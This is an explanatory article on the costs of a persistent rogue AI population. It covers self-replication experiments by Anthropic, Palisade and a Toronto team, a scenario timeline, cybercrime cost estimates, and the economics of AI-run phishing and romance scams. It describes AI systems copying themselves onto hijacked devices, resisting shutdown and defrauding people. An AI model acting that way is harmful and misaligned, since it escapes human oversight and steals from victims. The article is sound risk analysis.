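# The lasting costs of a rogue AI population that is contained but cannot be eradicated

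## What is the nuisance scenario?

A rogue AI population is a group of AI systems that run under no one's control and sustain themselves by copying themselves and obtaining computing power. In the nuisance scenario, such a population persists for years and does steady harm but stays too weak to cause a catastrophe. People would live with it roughly as they live with spam and computer viruses. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a range of outcomes for AI systems that replicate on their own, from "a minor annoyance", comparable to a malignant spam bot, to costly attacks that are hard to reverse. The nuisance scenario covers the low end of that range and much of the middle.

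The closest precedent is the botnet, a network of hijacked devices that work together without their owners' knowledge. Botnets date from the early days of the internet, and they are still around (The Korea Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026). Criminals use them to send spam, plant malicious software and swamp companies with bogus traffic. Police can arrest the person operating a botnet, but a rogue AI population has no human operator.

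### Three assumptions

The scenario first assumes that the population sustains itself. An AI model is a file of trained parameters that needs a computer to run it, so every copy needs processing time that somebody pays for. A copy could run on hijacked devices, or use a customer's stolen credentials to run on a commercial AI service at the customer's expense. It might also earn money. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has suggested a copy could sell its services through a digital freelancing site. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that have less to copy. Agents of the OpenClaw type consist of a few text files and an open-source framework, and they use a language model hosted elsewhere, so they can replicate by copying only the text files.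 In all these cases, each copy must on average produce at least one replacement before someone removes it. Otherwise the population dies out and its costs stop.

The second assumption is that removal never reaches every copy. Anthropic, as quoted in The Korea Times, says a population like this has "no centralized point to shut off". Defenders would have to clean machines one at a time, many of them in homes whose owners have noticed nothing. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026), some of the companies that made the devices have gone out of business, so their devices are unlikely ever to get a security update. The assumption would hold even if defenders repeatedly cleared 95% of the copies, provided the remaining 5% could rebuild.

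Finally, the scenario assumes that the population's power stays bounded. One reason to expect this is that cheap hardware provides little computing power. Anthropic estimates that a botnet of two million household devices would yield about as much AI computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Still, this is the least secure of the three assumptions. *Personality self-replicators* does not consider such agents a likely existential threat, but it warns that evolution among the copies could make the problem escalate quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further in September 2026, saying that within a year or less AI might hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet". The nuisance scenario sets such outcomes aside, without showing that they are impossible, to examine the harm the milder case would do.

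### One version, written out

Ånestrand (2025) describes a version of the scenario month by month in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, which branches off from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress. In his story, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after a developer releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Some people deploy it carelessly, while others release copies on purpose, with instructions and some starting cryptocurrency. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running. About 70% of them pursue income by legal and illegal means, 20% conduct cyberwarfare for states, 7% have assorted goals and 3% aim to destroy things.

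Governments in the story set up teams to hunt the copies and soon find that removing them all would mean closing most data centres, which no economy could bear. So they build systems to monitor computing power and go after the most harmful AIs first. If the authorities focus on the worst offenders, the survivors will mostly be copies that each do too little damage to justify the chase, and the remaining burden will be a great many small harms. In Ånestrand's story, though, copies keep drifting into the destructive group from the other three, so that group never quite disappears.

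Most of the money-making AIs he describes pay part of their income into anonymous accounts belonging to the people who launched them. He still calls these AIs rogue because nobody can recall them. The cost estimate can treat them the same as AIs that don't pay their launchers, since where the money ends up makes no difference to a victim.

Only about the first six months of the timeline fit the nuisance scenario. In February 2027 China steals a much stronger model, which then leaks and replaces most of the existing population. The population passes one million, a terrorist group starts work on a pathogen, and an engineered pandemic breaks out in August. The nuisance phase ends because a better model arrives from outside; the weaker copies had found no way to improve themselves beyond fine-tuning and better supporting software. How powerful a population can become therefore depends heavily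 on which models are loose, and that can change suddenly.

Events are also behind Ånestrand's timeline. By 12 October 2026, tens of thousands of copies should have been at large, but Anthropic wrote that day, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### How near the premise is

That sentence comes from *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. The report describes several separate experiments, and it is important not to confuse them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives a detailed account.

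In one experiment, the team linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a hundred-word paragraph would take at least five minutes. In another, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get itself running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware and succeeded on eight.

The replication test used eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, moved from device to device and set up a working AI model on each. It reached all eight devices in four of the five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on such devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a different, much smaller model on them. The team also made entry trivial by leaving a port open without authentication on every device. Saxton (2026)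 notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the report describes its results as an upper bound for this reason. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

So the only models that can reliably do the whole job are too large for the cheap devices. Extrapolating from past improvement on a general index of AI capability, Anthropic projects that a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer could close this gap by the end of 2026. Neither that projection nor the small models' record on individual steps settles whether a model that small could do the whole job. UK AISI cautions that success on every component task in its replication benchmark would not guarantee success at the whole, and the same caveat applies here.

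Saxton tested the low end of the hardware range on a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory, which also runs the lights in his house. A model with 1 billion parameters wrote about 13 tokens a second and passed six of eight simple checks, but it also issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of devices. The next larger model needed about 3.6 GB, which was more than the 3 GB the board had free. One evening's test on one board is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's picture, in which small devices can run a model comfortably but the model is not yet very capable.

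The other obstacle is speed. Anthropic estimates that the 9-billion-parameter model, running at the TV boxes' pace, would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host, whereas a conventional worm (malicious software that spreads by itself) can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years and finds the threat unimpressive. But that figure is the total work shared among all the agents, and their number grows with every infection. Under the generous assumption that each new host could start on the next one at once, 21 doublings of 28 hours would pass two million in under four weeks. A better reason for comfort is that copying files of several gigabytes between household devices creates a lot of network traffic, which defenders can spot.

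Results on more powerful machines look stronger. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do as hackers, reported that language models could break into a vulnerable computer, install a working copy of a model there and leave that copy able to repeat the process. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that within 12 months the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. These commercial models copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than their own. A small Qwen model running on a single high-end graphics processor also reached 33%. That result may matter more for the nuisance scenario, because anyone can download the model and nobody can recall it. In one run, according to Euronews (2026), this model spread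 from a single prompt through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the team stopped it.

A Toronto-led team followed in June 2026 with a prototype worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it has infected and uses them to plan its next attack. The team presented it as a way to prepare for such malware, according to Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. They kept the worm on an isolated network. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* adds that they left some operational details out of the paper for fear of misuse.

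The experimenters chose or built the targets in all of these tests. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes a critic, Jamieson O'Reilly, who likened Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". A well-run company network is harder to get into. This objection is weaker against the nuisance scenario than against a takeover scenario, because a nuisance population can run entirely on badly defended machines, and there are plenty of those.

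Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a standard study of the 2016 Mirai botnet, disputes how much is new. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he says he expects self-replicating models to appear but calls Anthropic's framing "somewhat of a misnomer". He thinks a real AI botnet would put a small coordinating program on most devices, rather than a full copy of the model, and that the program would take its instructions from elsewhere in the network. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new kind, and AI could take over that work. "It's not going to do new stuff," Bailey says; it will "change the economics between attackers and defenders." Engadget also asks whether the report was marketing, because Anthropic filed to go public soon afterwards. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, thinks worry about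 reckless competitors is the more likely motive. He would have put the danger point in the summer of 2027, some months from the report's date.

If Bailey is right, a rogue population would do the same kinds of things cybercriminals do now, but in different quantities, so the present costs of cybercrime are a sensible baseline. It would also go after targets that people now leave alone. Anthropic argues in The Irish Times that lightweight agents may be "much more willing than human attackers" to put effort into compromising large numbers of poor devices.

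Outside the laboratory, the nearest case in the news by late October 2026 still has human operators. On 21 October the security company Symantec described an attack agent whose full instructions it had captured with a decoy server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the agent looks for AI services that their owners have left exposed, uses them for its reasoning at the owners' expense, and may take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Symantec judged the design "meant to sustain itself", with each break-in able to fund the next, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. But the decoy never executed the agent's tools, Symantec gave no number of victims, and its researchers have no evidence of large-scale use, according to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать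 серверы без участия человека*. Laboratories' own agents have also broken into outside systems during tests, in four incidents that Anthropic has disclosed, but a break-in is only one step of the cycle. None of these cases is an AI population that sustains itself without people. The lack of a sighting is only weak evidence that no such population exists, because one that hid well would be discovered late.

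### Four kinds of cost, and the harm ratio

A count of the damage has to separate four kinds of cost, because different people bear them and they grow for different reasons. Direct loss is money or property taken from a victim, including the processing time a hijacked computer spends on someone else's work. Response cost is what the victim then spends on investigation, repair and recovery. Defence cost is what people spend beforehand to prevent incidents. Indirect cost is harm beyond the incident and its repair, such as lost business, services that people stop using, and lower trust. When an attack with the Mirai botnet hit Sony's PlayStation Network in 2016, Sony put its lost net revenue at about $2.7 million, according to Engadget. That was an indirect cost, because it came from lost business and not from money the attackers took.

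Defence and indirect costs do not depend on any particular theft. In a year when a rogue population stole almost nothing, companies would still pay for the filters and identity checks that kept it out, and customers would still put up with them.

The harm ratio is the total cost to everyone else divided by the attacker's gain. Suppose a thief tears copper pipe out of a house and sells it for $10, and the owner pays a plumber $200 to repair the damage. The ratio is 20. If the owner and four neighbours then spend $50 each on better locks, the total cost rises to $450 and the ratio to 45, even though the thief gained nothing more and stole nothing from the neighbours.

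The harm ratio is useful here because a self-sustaining population must obtain at least enough money or stolen processing time to cover its running costs. Multiplying those costs by the ratio gives a first estimate of the burden on everyone else. The estimate depends heavily on how the population gets its resources. A scam that moves money from victim to swindler has a ratio close to 1, before counting the cost of investigations and precautions. The ratio can be much higher for a model spread over 15 hijacked TV boxes, which gains processing time worth very little, while replacing the boxes would cost their owners about $825.

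Two corrections lower the estimate. Rogue AIs would steal from some victims whom human criminals would otherwise have robbed (an effect called displacement), so total losses would rise by less than the amount the AIs steal. People also already pay for locks, filters and security staff because of human criminals, so only the extra spending counts as a cost of the rogue population.

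## What does cybercrime cost today?

The current cost of cybercrime is the baseline for judging what a rogue AI population would add. Published estimates run from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. The most careful recent attempt to narrow that range is *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They gathered 27 estimates, including 20 they calculated from other organisations' data, and then built their own from the sources they trusted most. Their estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Other researchers commented on drafts, but the report has not been formally peer reviewed.

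The $500 billion covers computer break-ins and online fraud. One reason to include fraud is that most people who steal personal data do so to sell it to fraudsters, so much of the harm from a break-in comes later, through fraud. The estimate counts direct losses, response costs and defence costs. It leaves out indirect costs, which are harder to measure, although Lukosiute and colleagues think the harms they could not quantify may well exceed the direct ones. They also define direct loss more narrowly than this reference does, counting only money, so the estimate omits processing time stolen from hijacked computers.

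### Individuals and defence

Individuals' direct losses make up about $200 billion of the total. The estimate starts from a 2020 survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, which asked roughly 10,000 American adults whether they had fallen victim to any of six crimes, including card fraud, extortion and online purchases that never arrived. For each crime, Lukosiute and colleagues multiply the average loss by the share of people affected. The six crimes together come to about $49 per adult per year, including $38 from bank and card fraud.

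They then raise the $49 by 25% for inflation and divide it by 30%, because the six crimes made up roughly 30% of the crimes against individuals in FBI complaint data. That gives about $204 per American adult. Multiplying this by 267 million adults, and then by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to American GDP, gives a worldwide total of about $207 billion.

The 30% is the least certain input. The report also gives 14% for 2024, because cryptocurrency and investment scams, which the survey did not ask about, have grown a lot since 2020. Using 14% would put individuals' losses at about $444 billion and the overall total at about $740 billion, which is still inside the confidence interval. The estimate could also be too high, because people tend to report what they lost at the time, and some later get money back from a bank or an insurer.

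The $100 billion estimate for defence is based on less evidence. Three market research firms put worldwide spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion, and Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a rough midpoint. Some of that money pays for cleaning up after incidents, which the business figure already includes. Lukosiute and colleagues have no data on how much, so they assume half, which leaves $100 billion.

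### The business figure, step by step

The other $200 billion is what businesses and public bodies lose to cybercrime and spend responding to it. This estimate is based on the British government's 2025 survey of 2,180 businesses. Of these, 43% reported a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those suffered harm, such as stolen money or lost access to files. The harmed businesses put the average cost of their worst incident at £8,260. The table shows the rest of the calculation.

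| Step | Multiply by | Running result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the worst incident, averaged over all businesses | 43% × 16% × £8,260, converted to dollars | $726 per business | Survey |
| From the worst incident to all incidents in the year | 3 | about $2,180 per business | Judgement |
| All British businesses with employees | 1.43 million | $3.1 billion | Official count |
| From the private sector to the whole economy | 1.8 | $5.6 billion | GDP ratio, by judgement |
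| From Britain to the world | 32 | about $180 billion | GDP ratio, by judgement |

Lukosiute and colleagues round the result up to $200 billion. They class about $125 billion of it as response cost, which leaves about $75 billion in direct losses.

They label three of the multipliers as subjective, but some are more subjective than others. The 1.8 and the 32 come from real economic statistics, and are subjective only in assuming that a British hospital or an Indonesian factory loses as much to cybercrime, relative to its output, as a British business does. There is almost no evidence for the 3. The survey asked only for the cost of the worst incident, while the average breached business reported about 20 attacks a year. If all the other attacks cost nothing, the right multiplier is 1 and the business figure falls to about $60 billion. If every attack cost as much as the worst one, the multiplier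 is 20 and the figure is about $1.2 trillion. Depending on this one guess, the overall total could be anywhere from about $360 billion to about $1.5 trillion, and the upper figure is well above the top of the confidence interval.

A multiplier much nearer 1 than 20 seems right. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the median cost of the worst incident, among all businesses that had a breach or attack, was £0. Most of these attacks are phishing emails, which someone deletes. A business that lost nothing to its worst attack presumably lost nothing to the others either.

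The £8,260 average is less reliable than it looks, even though it comes from a survey. The UK government has stopped publishing average costs because, with a few very large losses among many small ones, the mean "is not a robust statistical indicator". The new edition gives percentiles instead. Half of the harmed businesses put their worst incident at £560 or less, and 95% put it at £15,000 or less. With that spread, the average could reach £8,260 only if the most expensive 5% averaged roughly £100,000 each. The sample has only 169 harmed businesses, so the average would depend on about eight of them. The 2025 sample may have looked different, but its average must have had the same weakness.

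The average could still be too low, because a sample this small can easily miss the rare disaster at a company with 100,000 employees. Lukosiute and colleagues think it may well have done so. The same survey, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), also put the average cost of the worst incident at £1,600 across all breached businesses, including those that reported no harm. Starting from £1,600 and keeping the other multipliers gives a business figure of about $218 billion. The choice of starting point affects this figure much less than the multiplier of 3 does.

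### Why other totals differ

The figure that appears most often in the news is far smaller. People reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, up 26% in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*. This total covers only filed complaints, nearly all from Americans, and most victims never file one. It also leaves out most of what victims spend afterwards. For example, the reported ransomware losses of just over $32 million exclude the cost of restoring systems.

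Lukosiute and colleagues extrapolate from the complaints to a worldwide cost. They multiply the 2024 total of $16.6 billion by 3.8 to scale it to world GDP, then divide by the share of cybercrimes that victims report. The result is about $70 billion if victims report 90% of cybercrimes and about $630 billion if they report 10%. With the 2025 total, the same method would give about $88 billion to $793 billion.

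The low reporting rate is much more realistic. The head of IC3 has said that it heard from only 10% to 12% of American victims in 2016, and Britain's National Crime Agency estimates a rate of about 14%. But people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain than people who lose $50, so multiplying by ten probably exaggerates the missing losses. The complaints roughly measure direct losses, so the fair comparison is with those alone. GovAI's figure for direct losses is about $275 billion for individuals and businesses together, which is well within the range.

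At the other extreme, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published three models in 2018 with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that none of these is an estimate of what people actually lose in a year. The first two models add up what companies would lose if attacks on all their exposed assets succeeded, without accounting for how likely an attack is. The second counts every asset as exposed, which RAND acknowledged would include a cornfield. The third starts from about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database, then assumes that every company in a sector loses the same share of its revenue as the companies in the database did. Taken as a yearly loss, $22.5 trillion would be about 22% of world GDP. RAND was studying exposure, so anyone who quotes its totals as damage is misusing them.

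*Global Cybercrime Damage Cost Predictions in USD, 2025 to 2031* (2025), from the research and publishing firm Cybersecurity Ventures, puts the cost at $10.5 trillion for 2025. This total should be higher than GovAI's because it includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property, fines and damaged reputations. But indirect costs would have to be some 20 times everything GovAI counted to account for the gap of about $10 trillion.

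How the company reached the number is a bigger problem. Cybersecurity Ventures (2026) explains that it has been "compounding upward" from earlier figures of $3 trillion for 2015 and $6 trillion for 2021. Six trillion dollars growing at 15% a year for four years is $10.5 trillion. So the 2025 figure is an old estimate plus an assumed growth rate, and it uses no data on what victims lost in 2025. It would be a poor baseline for this reference because it would make almost any harm from rogue AIs look negligible.

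### What criminals take and what everyone else spends

For the nuisance scenario, the total cost of cybercrime matters less than how it divides between the criminals' takings and everyone else's costs. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019), the standard work on this, repeats the group's 2012 study. It found that for many computer crimes, defence spending and indirect losses together exceed what the criminals take.

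These figures are rough amounts per citizen per year. Older offences that have moved onto computers, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost a few hundred dollars or euros. Payment fraud and similar crimes, which computers have transformed, cost tens of dollars. Crimes that computers made possible cost tens of cents. But defending against botnets and other systems that criminals use for payment fraud and the newer crimes costs tens of dollars. The overall pattern had not changed in seven years, despite the arrival of smartphones and cloud computing.

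Spending on defence against the new computer crimes and payment fraud is of about the same order as the losses from them. It is about a hundred times the losses from the new computer crimes alone, but that ratio overstates the imbalance because the same defences also protect against payment fraud. The ratio is very high for crimes like spam and device hijacking, where the attacker earns little and many people have to protect themselves.

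GovAI's newer figures are quite different. It estimates that criminals take about $275 billion, victims spend about $125 billion on response, and defence costs another $100 billion. That would put the harm ratio for cybercrime as a whole at about 1.8. This isn't a clean test of the older result, since Lukosiute and colleagues leave out indirect costs and had to assume how much security spending counts as defence. But the mix of crimes has also changed. According to IC3, the losses reported in 2025 included $8.6 billion from investment scams, $3 billion from business email compromise, and $2.1 billion from fake technical support. In business email compromise, criminals trick a company into paying them, often by posing as a manager or a supplier. Together, these three crimes account for about two thirds of the FBI's total. The victim usually sends the money in such scams, which keeps the harm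 ratio low.

A ratio of 1.8 is a reasonable starting point for a rogue population only if the population supports itself mainly by fraud. One that hijacks cheap devices would look more like the botnets that Anderson and colleagues studied, with a much higher ratio. They concluded that it would be rational to spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on response, and they hoped for better-funded law enforcement, particularly against the people who run the infrastructure that other criminals use. That advice would also need changing for a rogue population, because nobody runs it and arrests could do little to replace the spending on defence.

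### Would the extra cost show up?

If a rogue population added $1 billion a year to the world's cybercrime losses, a baseline of $500 billion would rise by 0.2%. An extra $10 billion would raise it by 2%, and an extra $100 billion by 20%. These amounts matter for policy because, as Lukosiute and colleagues note, California's AI safety law uses a threshold of $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities refers to hundreds of billions. They conclude that cybercrime data are too poor to detect such increases directly.

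One reason is the wide confidence interval. An extra $100 billion would double the total if the true baseline is $100 billion, but add only a tenth if it is $1 trillion. But the statistics would show an increase if their errors stayed constant from year to year, just as bathroom scales that always read five kilos too high still show weight gain.

Extra harm from rogue AIs would be hard to detect in the existing cybercrime statistics. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, and nobody can say how much of the rise came from more crime and how much from more people filing complaints. In the British survey, the share of businesses reporting a breach fell from 50% to 43% in one year and then stayed there, according to the UK government. Ordinary changes in these two measures are about as large as the change that $100 billion in extra harm would cause, and much larger than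 the change that $10 billion would cause. Displacement would make the harm even harder to detect, since losses to rogue AIs would partly replace losses to human criminals.

Labelling the cases that involve AI would help only a little. The FBI's 2025 report includes its first section on AI, which links more than 22,000 complaints to the technology, according to Help Net Security. But victims can mention AI only if they noticed it, and even then they would rarely know whether a person was running it. Some victims would not know that anything had happened. The British survey covers only breaches that businesses identified, and the owner of a hijacked TV box is unlikely to appear in any survey.

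Lukosiute and colleagues propose tracking a representative set of crimes instead of the total, using signs such as AI-generated code in malicious software, talk on criminal forums and changes in the labour that fraud operations use. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether AI had raised the damage from each crime by an agreed amount, such as 20%. That could work for criminals who use AI as a tool. But a population without operators might never discuss its methods on a forum or hire anyone, and looking for the copies themselves, on infected machines and in decoy servers like the one Symantec used, would be an easier way to find it. With a count of the copies and an idea of what each needs to keep running, researchers could use the harm ratio to estimate the cost without having to detect a 2% change in a total that nobody can measure to within a factor of two.

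## What happens to scams when labour is nearly free?

Scams are the most likely source of money for a rogue population, since they already account for most of the losses that victims report to the FBI. Running a scam mainly takes time, which the scammer spends writing to strangers and keeping the ones who answer talking. A language model can do that work for a few cents. How much scams would increase depends on how many people are safe now only because cheating them takes too much labour.

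A scammer can expect to profit from approaching someone if the chance that the target pays, multiplied by the sum taken, is greater than the cost of the approach. Suppose that one target in 200 pays. If each approach takes $5 of labour, the scammer has to steal an average of $1,000 from each victim to break even. If it takes $0.05 of computing instead, the break-even sum falls to $10.

The lower threshold exposes people whom the higher one protects. Somebody with $300 in the bank is not worth a $5 approach, however gullible. Speakers of minor languages are fairly safe too, because a gang would have to find someone who speaks the language and recover the cost from few targets. In poorer countries p may be as high as anywhere, but V is low. These people form a long tail of victims who are each worth very little.

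The tail contains many people but little money. If a rogue population approached a billion people once, and one in 200 of them lost $10, five million victims would lose a total of $50 million. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that criminals take $275 billion each year, so this would be about 0.02% of that amount. If each victim also spent two hours dealing with the scam, and their time was worth $5 an hour, the total cost to victims would be twice what the scammers gained.

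Scammers now turn away people with little money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders of the romance-baiting industry in South-East Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into it. In romance baiting, the scammer befriends a stranger over weeks of text messages, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Workers have to find out a target's job, city and investment experience in the first few conversations, and they drop people with limited means. The remaining victims lose a lot. Americans filed 61,559 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $7.2 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). That is about $117,000 per complaint.

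### What a phishing email costs

The best data on c come from trials of spear phishing, in which the attacker writes each email for a particular person or group. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails and did not know the study was about phishing. The team split them into four groups of about 25 and counted how many in each group clicked a link.

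Ordinary spam, toned down until email programs accepted it, got 12% of its recipients to click. An email written by human experts, offering a research collaboration, got 54%. An AI system that researched each person on the web before writing to them also got 54%, and the same system with a human editor got 56%. The groups were so small that the gap between 54% and 56% is less than one person, so the editor had no measurable effect. Doing the whole job by hand took about 34 minutes per target, while the AI cost roughly four cents per target.

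A year earlier, the experts had been well ahead. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), by some of the same researchers, found that 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, while 69–79% clicked on emails that followed an expert method. The two trials used different people and emails, so their click rates are not directly comparable, but the experts no longer had a lead in the later trial.

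University volunteers may not be typical. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, who knew only that they had joined a study about emails. Twelve worked, a rate of 4.5%. The emails came from shared templates, which may explain part of the drop from 54%.

Heiding and colleagues had no data on how many clicks end in a theft, so they used 2.35%, the median rate at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. They assumed an average theft of $136, based on an industry estimate. The table shows the smallest theft that would cover the cost of an email at the same click and payment rates. It leaves out the one minute of human attention per AI email that Heiding and colleagues allowed for, since a rogue population would have no human staff.

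| Email | Cost per email | Recipients who pay | Smallest profitable theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert at the average US wage | $17.29 | 1.3% | about $1,360 |
| Human expert at the average Russian wage | $2.75 | 1.3% | about $215 |
| AI, at the university click rate | $0.05 | 1.3% | about $4 |
| AI, at the older volunteers' click rate | $0.05 | 0.1% | about $48 |

At $136 a theft, the human expert loses money even on Russian wages, while the AI makes money in both trials. The 2.35% rate is the weakest figure here. At the lowest rate that Heiding and colleagues consider, 0.6%, the threshold in the last row rises to about $186 and the AI loses money as well. They also note that their model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into cash, so it probably overstates the profit from every kind of phishing.

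The estimated cost of building the AI system is about $16,000. With a middling payment rate, a human phisher would have to target some 10,000 people to recover that. A rogue population would pay it at most once, because each new copy would come with the software.

Personal details that take little labour to gather help scams less than one might expect. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had 180 American workers judge simulated phishing emails that drew on up to four levels of information about them, from the name of the workplace to a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level made an email only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, although it raised by 28% the odds that participants would say they would click. Participants knew that the emails were fake, so their answers are weak evidence of how people behave with a real inbox. They explained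 that details that fitted their work made an email more believable, while vague or wrong details made it look fake. A weak model that gets details about its targets wrong could therefore write less convincing scams than one that leaves such details out.

### Why scam emails are so bad

Herley (2012) argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that the implausible story in the Nigerian prince email helps scammers. Sending the email takes almost no work, but talking to everyone who replies takes a lot, and most people who answered a plausible email would get suspicious before they paid. An absurd story deters those people from replying.

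Suppose a scammer emails a million people. An absurd message brings 100 replies, and 20 of those people pay $1,000 each. A plausible message brings 10,000 replies, and 50 people pay the same amount. If each conversation costs $20 in labour, the absurd message earns $18,000 and the plausible one loses $150,000. If each conversation costs $0.20, the absurd message earns just under $20,000 and the plausible one earns $48,000. The plausible message earns more once a conversation costs less than about $3.

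The extra 30 victims in this example are people who would not have believed the prince's story. When conversations are expensive, scammers have a reason to send messages that most people will dismiss. Cheap conversations remove that reason and also make it worth searching for victims where they are rare. Herley showed that as the density of potential payers falls, the share of them that a scammer can profitably attack falls much faster, because the effort wasted on everyone else uses up the income.

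Herley's explanation of present-day scams may be wrong. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may send the Nigerian email because it is cheap and familiar, and it may mostly fail. But whether scammers write badly on purpose or because they can't afford better, they should write well once good writing and long conversations cost almost nothing.

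### Can a model keep the conversation going?

Gressel and colleagues examined how a division of about 300 people at a scam company in Myanmar organises its work. They found that 87% of the staff only make first contact with targets and build their trust, by text message and largely from scripts. When a target is ready to invest, these workers must hand the target over to senior staff, who take the money.

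The team ran a week-long trial to see whether a model could build trust. Each of 22 participants chatted with two partners on WhatsApp and believed both were human. One partner was human, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants (roughly ten people) and the human partners with 18% (roughly four). Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI.

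This is good evidence that a model can pass as a friend for a week, but weak evidence that it beats professional scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. They asked people to install a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which may have been more appealing. Participants had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop answering at any time.

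The slow hardware described earlier would be less of a handicap here than it might seem. The agent in the trial wrote 10 to 30 words at a time and waited minutes before answering, to seem human. Anthropic's linked TV boxes would need at least a minute and a half to write 30 words, which is a normal delay between friends. But they would have to run a far weaker model than Claude and could manage very few conversations at once.

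All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily at work to translate, polish and draft replies. Their target languages included Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. All of these are widely spoken, so the interviews do not yet show scammers moving into smaller languages. The researchers found no gang that had automated a whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle is cost, because trafficked workers are still cheaper than paid access to an AI company's models.

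So labour is already nearly free for these gangs, though the workers suffer terribly. A rogue population running on stolen computing power would not pay an AI company's rates, and could undercut the gangs. It might also choose different victims. If a gang automates the chatting, its few senior specialists will limit how many victims it can handle, and they will want the richest ones. A population that did every stage itself would not have that limit, so it could pursue $50 thefts too.

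There is better evidence on whether an AI can get people to part with money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at UK AISI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, AI systems tried to change people's views on British political issues and were more persuasive than every group of humans they were compared with, including elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by about 21 pence.

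These were paid volunteers giving pennies to a real charity, so the threefold advantage would not carry over directly to fraud. On political issues, the AI's lead came from its speed and the length of its replies. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. At the TV boxes' pace, a 294-word reply would take about a quarter of an hour, so a population running on cheap devices would lose this advantage. The AI did not need to be accurate, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and listeners could rarely tell them apart.

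The effect on political views also faded, from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading would protect voters better than scam victims, because a scammer needs the victim to stay persuaded only until the money is sent.

### What the FBI has counted

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses totalling $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that, out of $8.6 billion in investment fraud losses overall.

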